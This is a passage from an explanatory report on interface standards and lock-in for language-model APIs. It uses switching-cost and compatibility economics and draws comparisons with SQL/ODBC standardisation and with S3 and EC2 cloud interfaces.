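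A provider's own endpoint can lose information in the same way, as Anthropic's compatibility layer does when it ignores fields. The provider can fix this more easily because it can change the underlying service, while a gateway can use only what the provider's API offers. Neither a provider's endpoint nor a gateway makes reasoning portable, since Claude Fable 5.2's thinking blocks are tied to an account. If a gateway calls Claude through its own account, a customer who switches to a direct contract with Anthropic presumably loses the reasoning in any unfinished conversation.

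### Whose design becomes the standard

Critics can fairly object that Open Responses entrenches OpenAI's design. The charter defines its mission as a specification "built on the OpenAI Responses API". Programs written for OpenAI already fit most of it, but Anthropic and Google would have to maintain an extra endpoint that follows a competitor's design for items, events and stored conversations. OpenAI could also release a feature in its own API before proposing it for the standard, leaving the others to catch up.

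The April version gives this worry some support. According to Open Responses' *Changelog* (2026), that version added WebSocket connections with a 60-minute limit, which looks more like one company's operating policy than a rule every server needs. But it also made `logprobs` (token probabilities) optional in responses, which makes compliance easier for providers that do not return them.

The foundation's answer is neutral governance. Its chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, says its job is to provide a place to build standards "with no single company controlling the outcome". The transfer has legal substance, since a Linux Foundation entity now holds the trademarks and the code is under an open licence that lets others copy and modify it. How much the transfer shifts control over the design depends on the committee, where votes belong to individual maintainers.

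No formal standards body offers a ready alternative. Individuals have posted drafts on AI interfaces to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains HTTP, but anyone can post a draft. A draft carries no endorsement from the IETF and expires after six months unless its author renews it. It normally becomes a standard only after a working group adopts it and the wider organisation approves the result.

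By late November 2026, the project had published only its January and April versions, both from before the move, so the new committee had no record to judge. Who employs the maintainers would be one early indication of its independence. Better evidence would come from a disagreement, for example if the committee adopted a feature from Anthropic or a small host in a form OpenAI had not chosen, and OpenAI then changed its own API to match. If OpenAI instead kept its own version and most developers followed it, the critics would be right, regardless of the charter's terms. An Open Responses endpoint run by Anthropic or Google would be weaker evidence of neutrality, since either company might add one just because its customers asked.

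## What economic theory predicts about compatibility and lock-in

### When a move pays for itself

Let g be the monthly saving from changing provider, T the customer's planning horizon in months and S the switching cost. The move pays for itself when:

g × T > S

The same condition limits what the current provider can charge. If a rival's service is equally good, the customer stays as long as the extra charge totals less than S over the horizon, so the current provider can charge up to about S/T a month more than the rival. This estimate leaves out interest, risk and possible price changes.

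In a hypothetical example, a company could save $20,000 a month by moving its customer-support agent to another provider. Rewriting the interface code would cost $120,000, adapting and testing the prompts $160,000, and replacing stored conversations and hosted tools $80,000. The company would need 18 months to recover the total of $360,000. If both providers adopted a common format and the rewriting cost fell to $10,000, the total would be $250,000 and the company would recover it in 12.5 months.

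In this example, the common format removes more than 90% of the interface cost but only 31% of the switching cost. It changes the decision only for a company that expects to run the agent for between 12.5 and 18 months, since a company would stay anyway for a shorter period and move anyway for a longer one. Customers who stay may also benefit. If a customer expects to run the agent for one year, the most its provider could charge above an equal rival's price falls from $30,000 to about $20,800 a month.

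These results depend on the invented proportions. For a simple chatbot whose interface code would cost $20,000 to rewrite, with the other costs unchanged, the common format would shorten the payback period only from 13 months to 12.5. Coding agents that can rewrite the interface code also reduce that cost, without any agreement among providers. And a company that already sends some of its requests to a second provider has already paid much of S, so even a small additional gain can justify shifting more work there.

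### Counting the adapters

A common format can reduce the number of connectors that a whole market needs. If each of M applications must reach each of N providers, and every provider has its own format, developers need M × N connectors. With a common format, each application and each provider needs only one, or M + N in all. For 50 applications and 8 providers, that is 58 connectors instead of 400.

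Similar arithmetic applies to translators between formats. Four formats make six pairs, so translating directly between them takes six two-way translators. If every translation passes through a shared hub format, four are enough. The advantage grows with the number of formats. Ten formats would need 45 direct translators, or ten with a hub.

The actual burden is smaller than 400 connectors, because few applications need all eight providers. If each application used two, developers would need 100 connectors. Gateways also already serve as a hub.

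In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) write that such converters let everyone keep their preferred system, and that the party that benefits usually pays for the converter. But converters can work badly. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of device drivers, which translate between an operating system and hardware such as printers, and which engineers widely blame for more system failures than anything else. They think a dedicated standard may work better for heavily used interfaces, where performance matters. That is a reason to use a common format in busy applications, even if a gateway can already reach every provider they need.

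### Why a leading provider may refuse compatibility

The switching condition takes the providers' choices as given. Economists have also modelled whether sellers would choose to make their products compatible. They had telephones, computers and video players in mind, so applying their work to language-model providers takes some judgement.

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) study products with a network effect, meaning that each user values a product more as more people use compatible products. In their model, rival products differ only in the size of their networks, and each customer buys one unit or none. A customer is willing to pay r + v(y), where r is the customer's basic valuation of the product and v(y) is the extra value of a network with y users. v(y) rises with y, but more and more slowly. If the products are incompatible, y is the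 number of customers of one firm. If they are compatible, y is the number of customers of all firms combined.

Each firm chooses how much to sell, and customers' expectations about network size must turn out to be correct. Firm i then receives this price:

pᵢ = A + v(yᵢ) − z

Here A is the highest basic valuation among customers and z is the total quantity all firms sell. Katz and Shapiro set production costs to zero. In equilibrium each firm's price, in the model's units, equals the quantity it sells, so its profit is the square of that quantity.

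In an invented example that satisfies the model's equations, A is 10, and networks of 3, 9 and 16 users are worth 5, 11 and 14 to each member. Consumer surplus is the value customers receive beyond what they pay.

| | Leader's sales and price | Rival's sales and price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | 9 | 3 | 81 | 9 | 72 |
| Compatible | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 128 |

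Compatibility benefits everyone except the leader, whose profit falls by 17. The rival gains 55, so it could compensate the leader, for example through a licence fee. If the rival has no way to pay and compatibility requires the leader's consent, the leader will refuse.

Katz and Shapiro reach the same conclusion more generally. Firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it. Small firms can be too eager for compatibility, because part of their gain is business taken from the leader, which does not in itself benefit society.

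A market leader, like any other firm joining a common standard, can veto it by refusing to agree, but another firm can build an adapter without the leader's consent. Compatible endpoints are adapters in this sense, since Groq could copy Chat Completions without any help from OpenAI. An open-weight host with few customers has the most to gain from building one, and hosts were among the early imitators.

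The choice is less obvious for a close rival such as Anthropic. How easily its customers can leave depends on which formats other providers accept, so offering an Open Responses endpoint would mainly make it easier for OpenAI's customers to try Claude. Anthropic could still profit from not offering one if customers who write for its own format stay longer, or if the endpoint would cost more to maintain than it would earn.

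OpenAI's behaviour fits the model poorly. A company whose format everyone was copying should have resisted compatibility, but OpenAI wrote Open Responses and gave it to a foundation. Farrell and Simcoe describe two motives that could explain this. Opening an interface can reassure makers of complementary products, such as agent frameworks, that its owner will not exploit them later. Firms also typically want to standardise the parts that complement their own technology while keeping their freedom where they have a technical advantage. Open Responses largely fits this second motive, since its rules for hosted tools and reasoning are loose.

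Katz and Shapiro's model probably overstates how much a common format would hurt the leading provider. In it, products differ only in their networks, so compatibility removes the leader's entire advantage. A provider with a better language model would keep that advantage under any format. The economic model also covers a single period in which each customer buys from one firm, whereas a company can split its requests among several providers and change the split every month. Katz and Shapiro declined to draw policy conclusions from their model.

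### When firms want to fight and when they want to agree

Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, distinguish a battle to establish a standard from ordinary competition among firms that share one. Rivals may all prefer the battle, all prefer to share a standard, or disagree. The table gives invented profits for two providers in each situation, with the leading provider's profit first.

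| Situation | Both use the leader's format | Both use the other's format | Each keeps its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would rather fight for the market | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Both want a common format, but each prefers its own ("battle of the sexes") | 8, 5 | 5, 8 | 3, 3 |
| The leader wants to stay apart and the other wants to match it ("pesky little brother") | 5, 6 | 4, 7 | 8, 2 |

The 6s are expected profits, before either firm knows who will win. In the battle of the sexes, a provider earns 3 if the two fail to agree, 5 if they agree on the other's format and 8 if they agree on its own. Agreement is therefore worth at least 2 to each provider, and agreement on its own format is worth another 3. Farrell and Simcoe point out that almost any method of reaching agreement works when this extra gain is small, but that firms push hard for their own design when the gain is large. The gain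 may come from customers' existing code, a head start in building products for the standard, or patents.

The kind of failure to expect depends on who wants a common standard. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) uses "fragmentation" for cases where everyone wanted one but failed to coordinate, and "forking" for cases where some firms wanted to coordinate and others did not.

OpenAI and Google could be in either a battle of the sexes, where each wants a common format of its own design, or a fight for the market, where neither wants a common format. Their newest formats have similar structures and different field names, which one would expect in either case. The transfer of Open Responses to a foundation may help to show which it is. If neutral governance reduces OpenAI's private advantage, a rival that wants a common format should find this one easier to accept. If Google and Anthropic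 still have no endpoint for it in a year or two, they probably either prefer incompatible formats or see little value in a common one.

A leading provider facing an open-weight host is closer to the "pesky little brother" case, in which a smaller firm wants compatibility and a larger one wants to avoid it. The host can copy a published format without permission, so the leader can stay incompatible only by adding features that are hard to copy. Stored conversations and encrypted reasoning limit compatibility in this way, whether or not the provider adds them for that reason.

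Hosts have less reason to keep their APIs incompatible with one another, because several of them may serve the same model. *Partial compatibility in oligopoly* (Innocenti and Menicucci, 2021) analyses three firms that each decide whether to adopt a standard technology and then compete on price. If the firms start out alike, adopting the standard never leaves a firm worse off than staying out, whatever the other two do. The firms in the paper each sell several products, so they resemble hosts only loosely, but the result is consistent with hosts' wide adoption of OpenAI's older format.

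### Why users may stay with an old format

A new format can fail even if no provider opposes it. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, consider a market where people already use an old technology and so form its installed base. When users have to switch to a new standard gradually, the first to move bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. Users may therefore stay with the old standard although they would be better off together on the new one, an outcome called "excess inertia".

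Suppose the author of an agent library adopted Open Responses in January 2026, when it was available mainly through its launch partners. The author also had to keep the Chat Completions code to reach other providers. Another author who waits until most providers accept the new format can avoid maintaining both. But if most developers wait, providers see little demand and have little reason to add the endpoint. Developers can get stuck this way even if they all prefer the new format, because none can be sure that the others will move.

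The opposite error is "excess momentum", in which people adopt a new standard too readily because they ignore the losses of those left behind on the old one. Developers who stayed with Chat Completions have suffered a mild loss of this kind, because they can't call tools with GPT-6 Astra. The more developers follow OpenAI to Responses, the less reason anyone has to improve support for the older format.

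Farrell and Saloner also find that a temporary price cut can permanently keep out a new technology, and that announcing a product early can decide which technology wins. A leading provider might need to cut prices only during the months when developers are choosing a format. Google's statement that its most advanced agent features will increasingly appear only on its Interactions API resembles such an announcement, since it gives developers a reason to learn that API before the features exist. In the model, either tactic can raise or lower overall welfare.

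Gateways weaken the inertia argument considerably. An early adopter of Open Responses who uses a gateway pays fees and loses some features, but that may be much less of a burden than maintaining a second set of code.

### Low prices first, high prices later

If a provider can charge a locked-in customer more later, it has a reason to spend money on winning that customer now. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the earlier example, the company would pay up to $360,000 in extra charges before leaving an otherwise equal provider. Two providers competing for its business at the start would each be willing to offer up to that amount in discounts or free credits. In the simplest version of the theory, competition forces them to offer the full amount, so the company receives in advance what it will later overpay.

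A common format may therefore not make models cheaper. If it lowers the company's switching cost to $250,000, the later overcharge and the opening discount both fall by $110,000, so the company pays the same in total. It would still benefit from being able to move more cheaply if its needs changed or its provider's models fell behind.

Farrell and Klemperer think it is usually misleading to assume that early discounts make up for later high prices. Providers may offer discounts worth less than what they later collect, or spend the money on marketing that does customers little good. Customers also buy the wrong amounts when prices start too low and end too high. For example, a team might design an agent that resends long documents at every step because tokens are cheap, then face a large bill when the discount ends. The harm depends on how well customers foresee later prices, but Farrell and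 Klemperer judge that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them.

The effects of lock-in also depend heavily on whether a provider can charge old and new customers differently. It can when it negotiates contracts one by one, as large companies often do. If it has a single public price per token, raising that price for existing customers also deters new ones. A provider with many existing customers then has more reason to keep its price high and leave some of the new business to smaller rivals.

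An open-weight host may therefore find it easy to win new applications and hard to win established ones. Two large providers may each concentrate on their own customers instead of competing for the other's, which keeps prices up for both. A common format would help most with winning established applications, since it makes them cheaper to move.

Compatibility can also weaken competition. When network effects are strong and products are incompatible, customers care less about which product suits them than about which will win. No firm can then rely on customers who prefer its product, and competition can be unusually fierce. Once the products are compatible, customers can choose the one they prefer, and each firm can charge a little more to those who prefer its product. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this can happen, but still conclude that incompatibility more often softens competition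 and protects established firms, that firms probably choose it too often, and that public policy should generally favour compatibility.

### How strong network effects are for model APIs

The fierce early contest in that objection depends on strong network effects, as does much of Katz and Shapiro's argument. They list three sources of these effects, the most familiar being that a product like the telephone becomes more useful as more people have one. Model APIs have little of this effect, because a company's support agent doesn't give better answers just because other companies call the same model.

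An indirect effect works through complementary products. Popular computers attract more software, and a popular request format attracts SDKs, agent frameworks and gateways. Katz and Shapiro's remaining source of network effects is after-sales service. Buyers of an unfamiliar car worry about finding a mechanic, and a company might worry about hiring developers who know an unusual API. Both effects apply to model APIs, but once other providers copy a format, its tools and trained developers are useful to them too, so customers can get much of the network's benefit without buying from the company that designed the format.

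Farrell and Simcoe report a prediction by Thomas Eisenmann, who studies platform businesses, that a single platform leader will dominate when network effects are strong relative to customers' demand for variety, the cost of using several platforms at once is high, and the fixed cost of creating a new one is high. Customers for language models want different models for different tasks, and gateways make it easier to use several. Training a leading model is expensive, but a host can enter the market with a model that somebody else trained. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the designer of one request format to capture the whole market.

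A single format is also less urgent when network effects are weak. Farrell and Simcoe note that digital images have many formats, including JPEG, GIF and PNG, because each suits different purposes and software can read several. For language models, a few request formats with good translators might be tolerable.

However, lock-in can occur without network effects. The company in the worked example would face the same $360,000 bill if it were its provider's only customer. Switching-cost theory therefore applies to model APIs more directly than the theory of telephone networks does, and its predictions cover prompts, stored data and contracts as well as formats.

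### Compatibility and innovation

Some economists also object that compatibility can discourage innovation. If rivals can freely use every improvement to a shared technology, each may leave the others to make the improvements. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model in which firms prefer incompatibility because it helps them sustain a high rate of innovation. They also report that committees produce agreement more often than a market battle does, but more slowly.

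Free riding seems a modest concern for a request format, because providers spend their research money mainly on models, and a competitor that copies a field name does not get the model behind it. Delay is a more serious concern. A committee that fixed a format in 2023, when Chat Completions appeared, would have had little idea what fields later reasoning models would need. Allowing vendor-specific extensions reduces the problem because the standard can arrive sooner, though it covers less. Farrell and Simcoe mention this compromise, which standards bodies often use to break a deadlock.

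### When providers raise other switching costs

The worked example held the costs of prompts, state and tools constant while the interface cost fell, but a provider can change those other costs. Suppose it responds to the common format by adding a useful memory service, which raises the cost of replacing state and tools from $80,000 to $190,000. The switching cost then returns to $360,000 and the payback period to 18 months, even though changing the interface now costs almost nothing.

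Farrell and Klemperer treat switching costs as something firms partly choose, and find that incompatibility is often more profitable than compatibility, especially for dominant firms. A leading provider and a close rival with customers to keep therefore both have a motive to make a change that makes switching harder. An open-weight host has less opportunity to do so, because customers who chose it for a model available elsewhere can compare it directly with hosts that serve the same model and store nothing.

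Customers can reduce lock-in if they anticipate the cost of switching. In the example, a company that kept its own copy of the agent's memory from the start might spend $30,000 on storage and code and avoid most of the added $110,000. Whether that is worth doing depends on how likely the company is to switch vendors, which it has to guess before it knows how prices and models will change.

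## Databases: SQL and ODBC

Databases offer a long test of these predictions, because their vendors have shared a formal standard, SQL (Structured Query Language), since 1986. A relational database stores data in tables, for example with one row per customer, and programs retrieve the data with queries. The SQL query `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Paris'` returns the names of the customers in Paris. A company whose programs contain thousands of such queries depends on the language its database accepts, much as a company that uses a language model depends on the model's request format.

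### How IBM's language became the standard

Don Chamberlin and Ray Boyce developed SQL at IBM in the 1970s during the System R research project, as Chamberlin recounts in an interview with Frana (2001). A small company that later renamed itself Oracle released the first commercial SQL product in 1979, two years before IBM's SQL/DS and four years before its DB2, according to SQLServerCentral. SQL's best-known rival was QUEL, the language of the Ingres database, according to a history of SQL from the University of Helsinki.

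In 1982 a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) began standardising a relational language. Gorman (2001), the committee's secretary since 1978, describes the work in *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?* Phil Shaw of IBM suggested the SQL/DS specification as a starting point and redrafted it, and the committee spent two years expanding his draft. By 1984, however, vendors everywhere were clearly building products that closely matched DB2, so the committee cut the text back to what the widest range of companies could readily implement. ANSI published the result in 1986, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published an identical document in 1987.

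*The Role of NIST in SQL Standardization* (Wills, Saranga and colleagues, 1997) attributes SQL's success to IBM's market power, a formal standard that reassured people no single vendor would own the language, and a federal purchasing rule. The order of events suggests that IBM mattered most. The purchasing rule dates from 1987, three years after the committee saw vendors copying DB2, so it may have hastened QUEL's decline but can't have started it. The makers of Ingres, which used QUEL, eventually added SQL to their product. The paper's signatories were executives at IBM, Informix, Oracle and Sybase, who wanted the government to keep supporting the standard and had little reason to ask whether QUEL was the better language.

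IBM's part resembles OpenAI's. Competitors were already copying the leader's design when one of its employees supplied the text for a common standard.

### A rule for buyers and a test for sellers

The purchasing rule was Federal Information Processing Standard 127, or FIPS 127, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 1993 version, *Database Language SQL*, made conformance mandatory whenever a federal agency bought a relational database. Agencies could use nonstandard features only when the standard ones could not reasonably do the job, and NIST warned that such features might make the database harder and costlier to replace later. Products also had to include a "flagger", which marks nonstandard SQL in a program. The prefixes on extensions in Open Responses give developers a similar warning.

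NIST also ran the conformance tests. Vendors paid for them, usually because a government tender required them, according to Route Fifty's *NIST draws fire to plans to halt testing* (1996). The tests covered SQL typed directly and SQL inside programs in C, COBOL, Fortran, Ada and Pascal, and NIST published the results in a list of validated products. A vendor that passed could sell to the federal government, probably the world's largest buyer of information technology at the time.

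In 1996 NIST announced that it would hand the SQL tests over to industry. Its officials cited tight budgets and a wish to work on newer technologies. Gorman, whose consulting clients included many small companies, told Route Fifty that each replacement test would cost about $4,000 to develop, or $1.2 million for a set of 300. He also suspected that the two largest vendors were keeping quiet because they would gain if testing ended. He may have meant IBM and Oracle, but both publicly asked NIST to continue in the February 1997 paper by Wills and colleagues. NIST's *Notice of Termination of Validation Services for Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (1997) nevertheless ended SQL validation on 1 July 1997. NIST (2003) still offered the test programs as free downloads in 2007, without support.

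The effect of ending the tests is uncertain. Gorman had predicted fewer vendors, higher prices and more proprietary features. By 2001 several vendors had left the standards committee, but he conceded that he couldn't attribute this to the end of testing, and he found no usable price records. A survey of vendors that year partly supports his prediction about proprietary features. Most were adding the main features of the new 1999 standard, but the vast majority did not intend to implement them as the standard specified. They might have done the same under NIST's programme, which had tested almost no vendors beyond the lowest level of the previous standard.

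Gorman (2004), in *The Role of Government in IT Standards*, reports that the tests saved federal agencies an average of $30 million a year by making purchasing more competitive, while the government spent about $600,000 a year on testing. He takes the saving from a 1995 government study, presumably the economic assessment by Marx and Link that NIST published that year. Gorman was campaigning for the tests, but even a tenth of that saving would have covered their cost.

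### How products could conform and still differ

The first SQL standard covered only what most vendors already had in common, and nobody could build a whole application with it. The 1992 version, SQL-92, was the first complete enough for building significant applications, according to Wills and colleagues, although no vendor implemented all of it. ANSI divided SQL-92 into three levels (Entry, Intermediate and Full), and NIST added a temporary fourth, Transitional, between Entry and Intermediate.

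FIPS 127 required only Entry SQL, and nearly all vendors applied for testing only at that level. Entry SQL, a minor improvement on the 1989 standard, had no data types for dates or variable-length text. It also had no outer join, which combines two tables but keeps rows without a match, such as customers who have never placed an order. Most business applications need all of these features, so vendors added them in their own ways. For example, Oracle marked an outer join with `(+)`, while Microsoft's SQL Server used `*=`. A program that used either symbol would fail on the other product, even though both products could pass every required test.

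Vendors had several motives for differing. HCL Software's *Standard SQL* mentions performance, competitive advantage and the features of local hardware. Some differences also arose because customers needed a feature before the committee had standardised it. Here is how a program fetches the first ten customers in alphabetical order:

```sql
-- PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite
SELECT name FROM customers ORDER BY name LIMIT 10;

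-- Microsoft SQL Server
SELECT TOP 10 name FROM customers ORDER BY name;

-- Older versions of Oracle
SELECT name FROM (SELECT name FROM customers ORDER BY name)
WHERE ROWNUM <= 10;

-- The SQL standard since 2008; also DB2, PostgreSQL and newer Oracle
SELECT name FROM customers ORDER BY name FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY;
```

The older Oracle version needs a query inside a query because Oracle numbers the rows before it sorts them. Without the inner query, Oracle would pick ten arbitrary customers and sort only those.

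A developer who moves a `LIMIT` query to Oracle gets an error message and can fix it. It is harder to notice when the same text runs on both databases but means different things:

```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE middle_name = '';
```

In PostgreSQL, a query for customers whose middle name equals empty text returns every such customer. In Oracle, the same query never returns any customers, and it gives no error. Oracle treats empty text as NULL, the marker for a missing value, and a comparison with NULL is never true.

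### ODBC, a common way to call any database

Even when two databases accepted the same query, programs had to send it to each one in a different way. The early standard described how to embed SQL in a language such as COBOL, and each vendor supplied a tool that turned the embedded statements into calls to its own library. A company that sold accounting software for Oracle, Informix and Sybase had to build and maintain three versions.

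In 1989 a group of vendors formed the SQL Access Group to agree on one set of function calls. Microsoft built on the group's draft and released Open Database Connectivity (ODBC) in 1992. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want a common interface, since its spreadsheet, Excel, became more useful when it could read data from any vendor's database. A formal standard for a closely related interface, SQL/CLI, followed in 1995.

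ODBC relies on drivers, each written for one database, and on a driver manager that chooses among them. Suppose a spreadsheet program asks the driver manager to connect to a data source that the user has named `sales`. The driver manager looks up the name in the computer's settings, finds that it refers to an Oracle database and loads the Oracle driver. The spreadsheet program passes its query as text, and the driver sends it to the database in Oracle's network protocol. The driver converts the returned rows and any error codes into the forms that ODBC defines. If the company later moves the data to Sybase, an administrator installs the Sybase driver and changes what `sales` refers to. Nobody has to edit the spreadsheet program, provided its queries also work on Sybase.

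This closely resembles a gateway for language models, and the name `sales` works like the alias `gpt` in Microsoft's gateway. However, an ODBC driver usually runs on the customer's own computer, so it adds no outside service that might go down.

ODBC does little about differences in the query itself. A query containing `LIMIT 10` still fails when a program sends it to Oracle through ODBC, and the query for empty middle names still returns nothing. ODBC does define neutral notations for a few things, such as `{d '1997-07-01'}` for a date, which each driver rewrites for its database. A program can also check through the driver which features the database supports, but its developer then has to write separate code for each case. Gateways have much the same limitation, because they rearrange the fields of a request and pass the prompt on unchanged.

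### What it still costs to move

*RISE* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much SQL written for one database runs on another. The researchers took 99 queries from TPC-DS, an industry benchmark for complex analysis, and adjusted them until all 99 ran on PostgreSQL. Only 12 ran on MySQL without further changes. But the failures had few causes. The researchers' software, which uses a language model to derive translation rules, needed only 13 rules to bring the number of correct queries to 97.

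They also translated 44 stored procedures, which are programs that run inside the database and may contain much of a company's business logic. ANSI's committee had no standard for these until 1996, and by then Oracle and Sybase had their own procedural languages.

| Method | Correct queries, PostgreSQL to MySQL | Correct stored procedures, PostgreSQL to Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools with hand-written rules | 68–76% | 0–14% |
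| GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, with error messages and up to three attempts | 83–91% | 77–82% |
| Rules worked out with GPT-4o (RISE) | 98% | 100% |

Stored procedures were thus almost impossible to move with the older tools, but language models have made moving them much easier. Both models in the table are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the remaining manual work has probably shrunk further.

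Checking a translation may now be harder than producing it. The two queries that Xie and colleagues failed to translate used `||`, which joins two pieces of text in PostgreSQL but means "or" in MySQL. The test data contained no matching rows, so both databases returned an empty result and the software counted the queries as equivalent. People found the mistake by reading the queries. Mistakes are also harder to notice in some target databases than in others. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) reports that PostgreSQL's strict rules tend to turn differences between dialects into immediate errors, while MySQL more often runs the query and returns a different answer.

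A reliable check of translated database code needs the old database's real output. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a tool for moving code from Oracle to PostgreSQL that has no Oracle system to compare against, so passing its tests means only that the new code works in PostgreSQL. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) describes a stricter method for more than 200 units of Oracle code. The researchers compared each translation with recorded Oracle output and ran disputed cases on a live Oracle database. A customer who wants this kind of check has to keep the old system, or good records of its output, until the move is over.

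How much a customer has to change to switch databases depends heavily on which features its programs use. For *Understanding and Reusing Test Suites Across Database Systems*, Zhong and Rigger (2024) ran the developers' own tests for three databases on rival products. SQLite's tests consist almost entirely of standard statements, and PostgreSQL, MySQL and DuckDB each passed over 98% of them. PostgreSQL's tests, in which 31% of statements are nonstandard, had an average success rate of only 28.1% on the other databases. Developers write such tests partly to exercise special features, so an ordinary PostgreSQL application would probably do better. Even in SQLite's tests, the division operator caused about 104,000 failures on DuckDB, because SQLite drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 7/2 is 3, while DuckDB returns 3.5.

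Correct queries can also run too slowly. One of SQLite's test queries, which joined more than 40 tables, took over a minute in MySQL with default settings and less than a millisecond after Zhong and Rigger changed one setting. Administrators learn many such settings for the product they run, along with its tools for backups, access rights and monitoring, and much of that knowledge is of little use with another product. The data may need changes too. *UniQL* (2026) reports that exact copies are not always possible because databases differ in their data types, naming rules and constraints.

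Licences add to the cost of switching databases, whatever the query language. A company that leaves a vendor gives up any permanent licence it has paid for and any discount it negotiated across several of the vendor's products.

Evidence on the total cost of migration is much weaker than evidence on translation. Xie and colleagues write that translating SQL typically takes 20–40% of a migration budget, but their source is a page on Amazon's website about one customer, Dow Jones, and Amazon sells database services. If the range is roughly right, 60–80% of the cost would remain even if every database used exactly the same SQL.

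### How far the comparison with model APIs holds

Open Responses' conformance tests have gaps, such as reasoning and hosted tools, much as NIST's SQL tests had gaps around dates and outer joins. SQL's history suggests that vendors will meet the tested level and feel free to differ above it. NIST could have raised the required level, because vendors needed its approval to make sales. Nothing in Open Responses gives a provider a comparable reason to pass a harder test, so large customers would have to apply that pressure.

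Switching databases is easier to check than switching language models. The SQL standard defines what a query means, so a customer can run the same query on the old and new systems and compare the rows. Customers who change models have to judge the quality of the answers as well as check that the program runs, because no specification defines the correct summary of a contract.

In other respects, databases are harder to leave than language models. They hold a company's records and often years of stored procedures. A language-model customer that stores its own conversation history and runs its own tools has much less to move than a typical Oracle customer.

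Model APIs also change much faster than SQL has. O'Reilly's *5.1 Brief History of SQL in Relational Database Systems* dates IBM's first papers on the language to 1974, twelve years before the first standard, and the standard took another 22 years to include a way to fetch the first ten rows. OpenAI replaced Chat Completions as its recommended format after two years. A committee for model APIs that worked at SQL's pace would standardise features that providers had already abandoned.

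## Cloud services: storage, virtual machines and Kubernetes

Cloud providers rent out storage and computing power over the internet, and the industry has tried several times to agree on common interfaces, with very different results. Rivals copied Amazon's interface for storing files without help from a standards body. Several attempts at a common interface for virtual machines failed. Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many machines, became a common interface backed by a foundation and a test programme.

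### Amazon's storage interface and its copies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched its Simple Storage Service, S3, in 2006. A customer creates a "bucket" and stores files in it, each under its own name. Most programs need only a few operations:

```
PUT /invoices/041.pdf       store these bytes under this name
GET /invoices/041.pdf       return them
HEAD /invoices/041.pdf      return the size and date only
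DELETE /invoices/041.pdf    remove the file
GET /?list-type=2&prefix=invoices/    list the names that begin "invoices/"
```

S3 stores a file as a string of bytes, whatever the file contains. When a program asks for the file back, the only correct answer is the same bytes, so a rival can easily check that its copy of the interface works. The rival also has to copy Amazon's method of signing requests, in which the program uses a secret key to compute a signature and the server repeats the calculation to check it.

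Google, Cloudflare, Backblaze and many smaller companies have offered storage that accepts S3 requests. Two open-source programs, Ceph and MinIO, let a company run compatible storage on its own machines. Microsoft developed a separate interface for its Azure cloud. A developer who moves to a compatible service usually keeps Amazon's SDK and changes the address and keys, much as Groq's customers did when they moved from OpenAI.

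S3-compatible services differ from S3 mainly in features beyond the basic operations. Cloudflare, for example, launched its service in 2022 without versioning, an S3 option that keeps the old copy when a program overwrites a file. The same `PUT` request succeeds on both services, but Cloudflare's doesn't keep the earlier file. Access rules, file labels and automatic deletion also vary. Most of these differences matter only to customers who do more than store and fetch files, such as those who rely on versioning for recovery.

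Amazon can also break compatibility by accident. In January 2025 it released SDK versions that added a checksum, a short code for detecting damaged data, to every upload by default. Several compatible services, including Cloudflare's and Backblaze's, rejected these uploads. Customers had to change a setting or go back to an older SDK until the services accepted the new uploads. Stored files were not at risk, and the basic operations have barely changed in 20 years. But any de facto standard has this weakness if its users depend on the original vendor's SDK, as many users of OpenAI-compatible endpoints do.

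### Virtual machines and the fight over EC2

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Amazon has rented them out since 2006 through its Elastic Compute Cloud, EC2. A request to start one might contain these fields, here with invented identifiers:

```
Action=RunInstances
ImageId=ami-0abc1234
InstanceType=m5.large
SubnetId=subnet-0def5678
SecurityGroupId.1=sg-0aaa1111
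```

Nearly every line refers to something inside Amazon's cloud. The image is a stored copy of an operating system, the instance type is one of Amazon's hardware sizes, and the last two lines name a private network and a set of access rules that the customer created earlier. A rival that copies the field names still has to supply an equivalent for each of these that behaves the same way.

Eucalyptus, a project that began at the University of California, Santa Barbara, let a company run a private cloud on its own machines and control it with EC2 and S3 requests. In March 2012 Amazon signed an agreement to support the Eucalyptus company's work on compatibility. Eucalyptus posed little threat to Amazon, since customers who learned Amazon's interface on their own machines could easily become customers of its cloud. Hewlett-Packard bought Eucalyptus in 2014, and EC2's interface never became a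 way to move between the large public clouds.

NASA and the hosting company Rackspace started OpenStack, another open-source system for building clouds, in 2010. Whether it should copy Amazon became a matter of public dispute. In July 2013, Randy Bias, whose company Cloudscaling sold a version of OpenStack, published an open letter titled *OpenStack's Future Depends on Embracing Amazon. Now*. He argued that OpenStack was harming itself by maintaining its own APIs and should adopt those of the established public clouds.

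Bias also disputed that OpenStack had an API of its own. In his letter, quoted in Virtualization Review's *The Cloud Report* (2013), he said that Nova, the component that manages virtual machines, had first offered Amazon's interface, and that what developers now called its native API was largely identical to that of Rackspace's public cloud. If so, OpenStack's developers were choosing between two companies' designs. Bias had his own commercial interest, but his criticism resembles the objection that Open Responses turns OpenAI's design into everybody's standard.

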